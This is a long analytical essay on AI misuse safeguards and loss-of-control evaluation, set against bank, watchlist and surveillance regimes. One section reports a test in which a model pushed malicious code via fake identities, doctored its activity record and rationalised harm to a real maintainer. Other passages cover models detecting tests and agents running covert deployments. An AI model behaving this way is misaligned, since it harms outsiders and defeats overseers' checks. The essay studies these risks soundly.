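Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot allow the benefits of this research while preventing the harm, because it cannot reliably tell what an expert intends. The company wants to keep filters for the most dangerous material and give vetted users access to more. OpenAI has similar schemes. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, announced wider access to OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for vetted developers and US government partners working on defences against disease. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets security specialists verify their identity to do work that might otherwise look like hacking. Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public, but Fable 5 is a public version with extra guardrails.

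Trusted access should reduce the harm from false positives. Once a virologist has verified her identity, the classifier no longer repeatedly blocks her legitimate work. The company can also investigate a few thousand applicants far more carefully than a few hundred million users, and it has the real name of any applicant who later misuses the model.

Vetting doesn't reveal what a scientist intends to do, though. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases had credentials, and at least some worked at real institutions with state funding. If those institutions had been in a country Anthropic serves, a check of their employer might well have approved them. This kind of vetting is mostly a check on institutions and governments, which may be sensible if the main worry is a state weapons programme, but it is less useful against an insider. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five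 Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though a later review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. Someone in his position would have passed almost any check.

Vetting also hides some false positives. A student without a supervisor, or a good laboratory in a poor country, may not qualify or may never apply, and a company that counts only wrongly rejected applications will miss them. De-risking by banks produced the same pattern. An AI company with a safe list of famous universities has little commercial reason to look for legitimate users elsewhere.

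### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known test of whether an AI company should go to the police involved violence rather than biology. In June 2025, OpenAI's software detected a ChatGPT account whose use broke the company's rules on violence. Human reviewers looked at the account, and OpenAI closed it. The company also considered telling the police, but it did not find credible and imminent planning, which was its standard for doing so at the time.

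In February 2026 the account's owner carried out a mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, in western Canada. After the authorities released the killer's name, OpenAI found that the killer had a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI reported that account to the police.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting. Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to them with a list of commitments, including direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. She also wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. She said OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June if the new criteria had been in place.

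The reviewers may have applied the rule correctly in June, since the killings came about eight months later, which is hardly "imminent". The revised policy still requires an imminent and credible risk, so if it would now cover the June account, OpenAI has lowered its threshold by more than the wording suggests.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria several months before the letter, so at least part of the change probably came before the killings. She does not say whether anyone applied the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. This precaution would have taken little work, because banned users are a small group whom reviewers have already found worrying, and the company had their conversations. Like the British rule on repeat referrals to Prevent, it would not have required monitoring more people.

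Nobody knows whether a referral would have saved lives; three referrals did not stop the Southport killer. It is also unclear how many other accounts looked as bad in June 2025. If OpenAI banned ten similar users, it should probably have reported them all, but if it banned 10,000, the police would have needed some way to rank the reports to find the one that mattered.

### More than 200 referrals

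On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, which it said were helping to disrupt violent plots (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It did not say how many conversations it had reviewed, which countries the cases came from, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

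OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer, aged 36, who allegedly spent two months writing to ChatGPT about plans to murder his son, a boy of eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators what the farmer typed but not what ChatGPT answered.

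Neither example is strong evidence. If the farmer meant to kill his son, the referral may have saved the boy's life, and 54 days in custody is a small harm in comparison. If he was venting, or if ChatGPT had been encouraging a fantasy, he lost almost two months of freedom for something he wrote to a chatbot. The missing half of the conversation might help show which happened. The referral also cannot be one of the 200 from the third quarter, because he was released on 13 August after 54 days and so went into custody around 20 June.

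The harm of a referral depends heavily on what the police do next, which OpenAI does not control. Suppose a shooting would kill five people, and each life is valued at $7 million, as in the usual American estimates. If a referral leads only to a conversation on the doorstep, costing $1,000 in police time and distress, the action threshold formula supports referral when the chance of a shooting is above about one in 35,000. If it leads to two months in a cell, which might do $100,000 of harm, the chance must exceed about one in 350. A company that refers cases around the world is setting one threshold for police forces that may respond very differently.

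So far, OpenAI reports far fewer people than banks do. Two hundred referrals a quarter is about two a day, from hundreds of millions of users, while American banks and other businesses file about 13,000 suspicious activity reports a day. But OpenAI volunteered information more often in three months than governments had made content and emergency requests in six. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026.

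The same page lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation in that half-year. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and software can recognise copies of known images. Threats of violence are much harder to judge. If a government began fining AI companies for every killer they failed to report, the companies would have the same incentive as banks to report defensively, and reports could soon far exceed two a day.

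OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, and has promised relevant data. It has not committed to publishing outcomes or error rates.

### Whether reporting violent users is mission creep

Almost all the harm in these cases is ordinary violence, which differs from catastrophic misuse in ways that matter for designing safeguards. A person planning a shooting may write about rage, grievances and a particular school, so the evidence is largely about intent. Someone planning a biological attack may instead ask technical questions that any virologist would ask. Anthropic thinks that users who openly state a malicious purpose are often not very sophisticated. Experience in detecting potential school shooters is therefore poor preparation for detecting a skilled biologist who conceals a plan for an attack.

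Ordinary violence is also common enough to learn from. If OpenAI recorded what happened after each of 800 police referrals a year, it could find out which signs predict an attack or an arrest and which mostly lead police to people writing fiction. Engineered pandemics are too rare to provide that kind of feedback.

By the test used for mission creep, the change in OpenAI's referral policy is a borderline case. The company's rules already covered threats and violence, so it wasn't quietly extending a system justified by biological weapons to crimes such as knife attacks, and it explained the change publicly. But no one with the power to reject the change voted on it. OpenAI agreed to it after Canadian ministers pressed for more action following a massacre, and the new policy also applies to users in countries whose governments took no part in those discussions. The process was more open than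 the FBI's searches under Section 702 were at first, but less accountable than passing an act of Parliament.

The limits OpenAI announced in October go further. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even if the detail is easy to find elsewhere. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of meaning harm. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations with people who seem fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause their accounts. There is a reasonable case for not feeding an obsession, even when the facts are public. The limits make work harder for people such as historians and journalists, though they can look elsewhere.

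Mission creep is a more serious risk for the records that make these safeguards possible. Anthropic argues that it needs to retain some data on how people use its models to detect biological misuse, since a service that keeps nothing cannot review a suspicious account's history. This is a good argument, and the chikungunya case supports it. But once a company keeps conversations to prevent pandemics, it can search them for anything. Anthropic's other September cases included a Russian buyer evading trade controls and a studio running fake dating profiles. Stopping them is worthwhile and easy to justify on other grounds. But a government could use the same records to find tax evaders, illegal immigrants or its own critics, and the danger of a pandemic would not justify those uses.

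### Checking who rents the computers

The measures described so far depend on the company that runs the model. Someone who wanted to avoid its safeguards could train their own model, but that takes a very large number of specialised chips. Most people who need that many rent them from cloud computing companies.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers, as banks do. For customers who rent more than a certain amount, providers would have to verify identities, find out who really controls a company, look harder at riskier customers, keep records and report suspicions. The government would set the threshold with the industry and change it as the technology developed, so that the rules applied to developers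 of the most advanced models and almost no one else. Egan and Heim see this as more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's use or cut off access at any time, while a chip is hard to take back once it has left the country.

Screening computing customers should be more practical than screening bank customers, because the threshold limits it to the very few who rent enough computing power to train a leading model. Banks have to watch millions of customers for illicit transactions that look like ordinary ones. If 300 computing customers met the threshold and a thorough check of each took 100 hours, the work would occupy about 17 people full-time for a year. Most of the 300 would be harmless, but those wrongly flagged would usually be large companies with lawyers who could handle the extra questions.

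Customers might stay below the threshold by splitting their rentals among several providers that don't know about each other, much as smurfs split cash deposits. Splitting the training of one model is harder than splitting cash, because the chips need to exchange data very quickly, but it is getting easier, and the risk would justify sharing some records between providers. Shell companies and resellers are a more immediate problem. The operator that Anthropic banned came back within days under new names, and a cloud company would face people just as persistent.

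Heavy fines for failing to report anyone "suspicious" would encourage the same defensive reporting and de-risking as in banking. It would be better to make providers report facts, such as the size of a training run and the verified owner of the account. Banks' currency transaction reports work this way. They provide little evidence of guilt, but employees don't have to guess at a stranger's character to file them, and nobody has to feel accused.

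The main limitation of the proposal is that catastrophic misuse may not require training a model. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a terrorist running a downloaded model on a rented server would fall far below any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses. Lowering the threshold to catch that person would mean checking everybody who rents a server, and terrorists would be as rare among them as among a bank's customers. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would not address every risk from AI. It is mainly a way for a government to find out who is building powerful models, which is useful but does not replace safeguards on the models themselves.

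### Reading the whole conversation

An AI company usually knows far more about a suspicious user than a bank knows about a suspicious customer. A bank sees a $400 payment to a chemical supplier, while an AI company may see the user ask about the chemical, explain what it is for, get a refusal, and ask again with a different story, which is evidence the bank never gets. OpenAI's reviewers look for such patterns across long conversations because a message that seems harmless by itself can look different beside the others.

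The company also has gentler options than a bank, which can report a restaurant owner it distrusts or close her account. A model can answer the safe part of a question, leave out one step, or ask what the information is for. These responses do so little harm that using them can be justified even when the person is almost certainly innocent. The best defence of data mining in counterterrorism rested on the same argument. As in cyber defence, the company can also hire people to attack its safeguards and fix the weaknesses they find, without waiting for a real attack.

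These advantages shrink when the user is careful. Anthropic's Russian buyer made mundane requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. The chikungunya platform split its customers' work between companies, so neither Anthropic nor its competitor would have seen all of it. Someone who spreads a project over five accounts and three AI companies leaves each company in the same position as the bank. Companies could compensate by sharing what they know about banned users, as Anthropic did in that case, but a shared list of suspect scientists would be a private watchlist. Someone listed by mistake could face lasting consequences, as Rahinah Ibrahim did, and there might be no court to order the name removed.

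Reading whole conversations is also intrusive. People tell chatbots things they would never put in a bank transfer, and a reviewer called Sarah told the Pulitzer Center that she used to feel as though her job was reading people's diaries. If users learn that an angry or despairing message can reach the police, some will stop writing such messages. Some of those users will be harmless, and a few may be people a calming answer would have helped.

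### When the blocked user can download a model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it without a classifier, a reviewer or a log. Developers train many of these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove that training. A traveller on the No Fly List has no comparable way around the ban. This ability to avoid controls is the biggest difference between AI misuse and the older preventive regimes, and it changes the value of nearly every safeguard described here.

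Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If that holds for dangerous biology, blocking questions about it on the best model delays a determined attacker by a few months. The delay may be well worth having, particularly if governments use it to prepare, but it is a much smaller benefit than stopping the attack. Once a free model can answer the same questions equally well, the block does little to hinder an attacker, but its false positives still frustrate honest virologists.

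A company should therefore review each block once open-weight models match the capability it restricts, and drop it unless there is still good reason to keep it. Sometimes there will be, because many would-be attackers are lazy or incompetent and will use whatever is already on their phone, and because running a large model takes some money and skill. These reasons are strong for shootings but weak for biological attacks, since someone who can culture a virus can probably also run an open-weight model.

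Blocking can also make an attacker harder to see, just as account closures made money harder to trace when remittance firms turned to cash. A researcher who gets only refusals from Claude has a reason to switch to a model that nobody monitors. The bird flu case turned out better because, although the classifiers kept the researcher away from Anthropic's strongest models, the weaker ones were useful enough to keep them as a customer for weeks, and Anthropic learned about the project from their messages. Deliberately giving a suspicious user a weaker model instead of a ban might be wise in some cases, but it would also mean helping slightly with research that the company considers dangerous while secretly watching the person who does it. The FBI has long used similar arrangements, and the people it caught had some reason to complain about them.

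## Preventing loss of control of AI

AI companies try to prevent misuse by looking for dangerous people among their users. Loss of control could happen even if every user meant well, so the companies also have to look for danger in the AI system itself.

### When the suspect is a machine

Nobody knows the base rate of catastrophes caused by AI systems acting against human intentions, because none has happened yet. The rate of smaller incidents is a poor substitute, since it depends on where people look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case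 as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million records. In a British test described below, models attacked outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. A company cannot use either rate to predict what its next, more capable model will do.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to look for conditions that could lead to a loss of control. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing. This would be far short of a catastrophe, but the risk is not purely hypothetical.

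Prevention matters more here than with human attackers, because the threat of punishment may not deter an AI system. If a company approves a flawed model, every copy has the flaw, and a copy assigned to check the others may overlook the same things. With airport screeners, if one is careless, the next may still find the bomb. But copying also lets researchers put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times, which they can't do with a suspected bomber.

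Wrongly flagging a model delays or restricts a product, whereas a mistake on a watchlist can strand a student abroad for years. Philosophers and AI companies disagree about whether AI systems have moral status. If some do, restricting them might harm them too.

### Two ways to misjudge a model

An evaluation for loss of control is meant to show whether a model will act against its developers' intentions when it gets the chance. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers this much harder than testing what a model can do. Evaluators can make two kinds of error: judging a model too dangerous to release when it would have behaved acceptably in use (a false positive), or passing a model that later does something dangerous (a false negative).

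A company releases perhaps a dozen important models a year, so it can spend months on each. A false positive rate of 5 percent would delay one model every year or two. After release, software has to monitor everything the model does, and it again produces many false alarms because nearly all of that activity is harmless.

A model's safety is also a matter of degree. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks, on average. A test of 100 tasks has a 99 percent chance of turning up no failures, but customers who give the model a million tasks will see about 100. Evaluators therefore have to decide how many failures are acceptable and how serious they may be.

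Officials who run watchlists have a reason to prefer false positives, because the public blames them for misses. An AI company has the opposite incentive, because it loses sales whenever it holds back a safe model, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If the company chooses its own action threshold, it is likely to set that threshold too high.

### The attack during a British test

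In July 2026, UK AISI challenged seven models to hack into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. To see the most that the models could do, it left them connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models went beyond the challenge in 10 of the 122 runs, taking 19 actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

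In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

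This was a near miss, but malicious code in one project would probably have done limited damage rather than caused a catastrophe. UK AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its own choices also contributed, since nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and mistaken instructions in some runs implied that the challenge had no permitted solution. But models sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

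*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tried to find out why the attack happened. On a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, added clues that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

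After about four added clues, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked in every replay, even with 16 clues. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Of the six other models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm.

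Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, but its arguments for this were bad. For example, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which any human programmer who uses such assistants might have. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that favours finishing the task.

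The researchers then tested eight models on 100 other simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. Four models did so in 0.3 to 8 percent of runs, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping, so it might attack if attacking were easier.

These experiments are good evidence that the July attack was not a fluke, and that giving a model the facts may not be enough to stop it. They don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary work, with the filters on. They also can't establish the cause, since the researchers had no details of how Anthropic trained the model and relied heavily on its written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

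### What a good test result is worth

Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. Anthropic may have fixed much of the problem, or the newer models may be better at detecting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

In the 100 challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (one that checks whether a model behaves as intended) in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. Later Claude models raised the possibility much more often. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of cases in a more recent test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

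Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes their test, and a dangerous one passes 20 percent of the time if it does not notice the test. If it does notice, it behaves well and always passes:

| How often a dangerous model notices the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 2.2% |
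| 2% | 22% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 60% | 6.3% |
| 96% | 97% | 9.7% |

In the last row, the evaluators have learned almost nothing from the pass.

This is a worst case, because a model that suspects a test might not change its behaviour. The evidence on whether models do so is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task in which models tended to cheat, saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 percent of runs to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

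*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed the results substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed them substantially in the opposite direction. So general suspicion may matter less than whether the model guesses what the evaluators are looking for. This possibility makes the 96 percent figure more worrying, because that figure counts suspicion of an alignment test in particular.

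A model's awareness that it is in a simulation can also make a bad result harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and a model might attack in a simulation because nobody can get hurt. But Mythos 5 also wrote that its targets were simulated when it was attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model states that it is in a simulation. This is sensible because a model that has mistaken real targets for simulated ones could do so again after release.

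### A threshold that Anthropic expected to cross

A company can also watch how fast its models are improving. If AI systems speed up AI research, models may develop dangerous abilities before people learn to test for or control them.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

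In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

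METR's staff then spent eleven weeks examining the question at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measure, an index of test scores, gave 1.9, and other analyses of the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by then.

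On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

There is a good argument for this precaution. The difference between 1.97 and 2 does not matter for safety, and a company that waits until it clearly observes a doubling will already have built the models that caused it. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress might require AI to make researchers about ten times faster, because research also needs computing power, but calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. If faster researchers then build AI that speeds them up further, there may be little time between the first clear measurement and the danger.

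The drawback is that outsiders cannot check an expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. The reason is plausible, since this might worsen the problem the threshold is meant to address. But the public then has to trust METR, which notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

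Anthropic also has reasons to make such an announcement too late or too early. It might delay if meeting the threshold brings extra duties, or hurry if it is about to sell shares to investors who would welcome rapid progress. It could reduce suspicion of either by publishing a numerical forecast with a date, such as 2.5 times the old rate by March, that others could later check.

### Perplexity as a legal limit

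In late November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

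To calculate it, take the probabilities p₁ to p_N that the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product of the probabilities is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower number means better prediction.

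A rule based on perplexity is attractive because an inspector with access to the model and a secret text could measure perplexity quickly, without judging anyone's intentions. Shavell's theory supports rules that are easy to check.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it as a measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for doing tasks well.

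The last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the legal limit on perplexity could keep building more capable agents without breaking the rule. AISI's researchers suspect that training which favours finishing the task contributed to the July attack. The limit could therefore encourage training that makes loss of control more likely.

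Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people, because language models were already better than people at predicting text when they were still bad at most jobs. A company whose product a regulator had blocked could reasonably ask a court why its model was more dangerous than a rival's with slightly higher perplexity, and the court could not answer from perplexity alone.

How reliable a proxy needs to be depends on the consequences of acting on it. The cash limit that triggers a bank's report is tolerable, even though some people evade it by splitting their transactions, partly because a report usually does the customer little harm. Perplexity could similarly be used, alongside measures of what models can do, to trigger a closer inspection. It should not be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may train or release a model.

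### Pausing on weak evidence

The case for pausing early starts from the threshold formula. Suppose a pause of several months costs $10 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of the catastrophe is above about one in 1,000, and weak evidence can justify believing that it is. Waiting for better evidence is risky when good test results are becoming less informative, and the first conclusive evidence might be the loss of control itself. By definition, people cannot correct a loss of control the way a company can end a mistaken pause.

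That calculation assumes that the pause prevents the catastrophe, whereas a less careful developer may simply get there first. Suppose two companies are racing to build a system that could escape control. If the careful one wins, the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, and if the careless one wins, it is 3 percent. The careful company has an 80 percent chance of winning:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%

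Now suppose the careful company pauses and uses the time to halve its own risk, but its chance of winning falls to 40 percent:

0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 3% = 2%

The pause has made everyone less safe. If the careful company had a large enough lead that pausing lowered its chance of winning only to 75 percent, the total risk would drop to about 1.1 percent. With these numbers, the pause helps as long as the careless company's chance of winning stays below 36 percent. If both companies paused and halved their risk, the total would fall to 0.7 percent, which is why people who favour pausing usually want everyone to do it. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down in September 2026.

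The argument about careless rivals is sound but convenient, because every company can believe it is the careful one. A company that uses it to justify continuing should be able to say how large its lead is and what it would do differently from its rivals. The argument is weaker if competitors copy or steal the leader's work, since slowing the leader then slows them too.

Weak evidence of danger is nearly always available, so if a rule required companies to pause after any alarming test result, they might never resume. The rule would also fall hardest on the companies that test most thoroughly, because they find alarming results most often. Some would respond by testing less.

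Both problems are smaller if a pause covers a particular activity and has stated conditions for ending. After the July attack, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work.

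AISI had no rival to overtake it, so it lost less by pausing than a company would. But a company could do something similar by withholding internet access from a new model's agents, or keeping the model out of the company's research, while it investigates a warning. If the warning is false, the company has lost a few weeks of one use of the model. If it is real, the company has contained the danger where it appeared, and a careless competitor has gained much less ground than it would have from a complete halt.

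## Safeguards for preventive regimes and their record

When UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, it decided what had to change before they could restart. Few preventive regimes have similar conditions for ending unless lawmakers or courts add them. Governments have tried several kinds of safeguard since the 1970s, with uneven results.

### Narrow purpose limits

A purpose limit restricts a power or database to the threat that justified it, which makes mission creep harder. An official's promise is a weak purpose limit. In 2020 Singapore's government told people that its Covid-19 system, TraceTogether, was only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told Parliament that the police could use the data in criminal investigations, and they had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, Parliament passed a law restricting police use of the data to investigations of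 seven kinds of serious crime.

A written limit works better if somebody can enforce it during the work. After September 2001, the US Treasury began collecting records from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. Under a 2010 agreement with the European Union, the Treasury may search these records only to fight terrorism and its financing. Before each search, an analyst must give evidence that the subject of the search has a link to terrorism. Independent overseers, including some chosen by the EU, check the searches and can stop them. According to official reviews, they have stopped a small number, usually because the search was too broad.

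The limit on collection was weaker. Europol, the EU's police agency, has to check that each American request for data is as narrow as possible. In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors found that the written requests were too vague and too similar for anyone to check this properly.

Purpose limits also let some criminals escape. A Treasury analyst who comes across a drug trafficker cannot search for the trafficker's other payments without a link to terrorism. Lawmakers who would not accept that should say so when they create the database. Otherwise, they will probably abandon the limit after the first murder that police could have solved with the data.

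### Sunset clauses

Sunset clauses are meant to keep powers from outliving their justification. In 2001, Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two were Section 215, the basis for collecting telephone records, and a provision that let investigators follow a suspect who kept changing phones. Congress kept renewing both, along with the "lone wolf" power it had added in 2004, sometimes for only a few months at a time.

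On 11 March 2020 the House voted 278 to 136 to renew the three powers with modest reforms. The Senate did not act in time, and the powers lapsed on 15 March. In May the Senate passed its own version by 80 votes to 16, after an amendment requiring a warrant for web browsing records fell one vote short. The Justice Department opposed the Senate's bill, and President Trump, who was angry about the FBI's surveillance of his former campaign adviser Carter Page, threatened to veto it. House leaders cancelled their vote on the bill.

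The clause worked in that the powers expired, but Congress never decided that they were useless or too intrusive, and majorities in both chambers had voted to keep them. The law also still let the FBI use the powers in investigations that had begun before the deadline. Surveillance under Section 702 has similarly continued since that law expired in June 2026.

Britain's experience with temporary powers is less encouraging. In November 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. Later versions of the Act were also labelled temporary, and a permanent law replaced them in 2000.

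A sunset clause forces a vote but not a review. A review could establish how often officials used the power, against whom, and how many of those people were harmless, though even a careful one could not establish whether catastrophes had become rarer, because a few quiet years are weak evidence. A sunset clause would be more useful if it required the agency to publish these figures on the power's use six months before the deadline, and required a separate vote on renewal.

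### Independent reviewers

Outsiders cannot judge the errors or results of secret programmes. One remedy is to give a few independent people access to the secrets. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, for example, has five seats. The president appoints its members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may come from one party. They can read classified files and question officials, but the government does not have to follow their advice. The board concluded that the NSA's bulk telephone records had made no concrete difference to any terrorism investigation it examined.

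The board has influenced surveillance policy. In January 2015 it reported that the government had accepted nearly all its recommendations on Section 702. The government did not follow its advice to end the telephone programme immediately, although Congress ended it later that year. In 2023 a majority of the board wanted to require court approval, with some exceptions, for searches for Americans in Section 702 data. The following April, the House rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

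The board is also easy to disable. From early 2017 until October 2018, it had too few members to act. In January 2025, President Trump removed its three Democratic members after they refused to resign. One seat was already empty, so the board had one member left and needed three for a quorum. A federal judge ruled the removals unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. The laws the board was supposed to oversee stayed in force throughout.

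Britain gives a similar job to one lawyer, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who has security clearance and writes regular reports that ministers must lay before Parliament. David Anderson, who later reviewed the mistakes the Prevent programme made before the Southport murders, held the post from 2011 to 2017. His 2015 report on surveillance helped persuade the government to require a judge's approval for the most intrusive warrants.

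An earlier reviewer, Alex Carlile, had less influence over the power to stop and search people without suspicion. He repeatedly said that the police used it too much. In 2009 he wrote that they were stopping people who obviously had nothing to do with terrorism, apparently to balance their racial statistics. The government restricted the power only in 2010, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it.

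A single reviewer does not need a quorum, but the post can be empty, as it was for about seven months in 2018 and 2019. The home secretary also chooses the reviewer. A fixed term, removal only for misconduct, and a rule that the old reviewer stays until a new one arrives would help. Lawmakers could go further and make the power lapse if the review post or board stays empty too long, so that a president who emptied the board would lose the surveillance power after, say, six months.

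### Notice and appeal

In 2004 Senator Edward Kennedy told a hearing that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him because his name resembled an alias on a watchlist. It took him more than three weeks to resolve the problem, even though he could telephone the homeland security secretary. Since 2007 travellers have been able to use the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, sending the Department of Homeland Security their identity documents and a description of what happened. If the problem is a similar name, the department gives them a number to enter when they book flights, so that the software can distinguish them from the person on the list.

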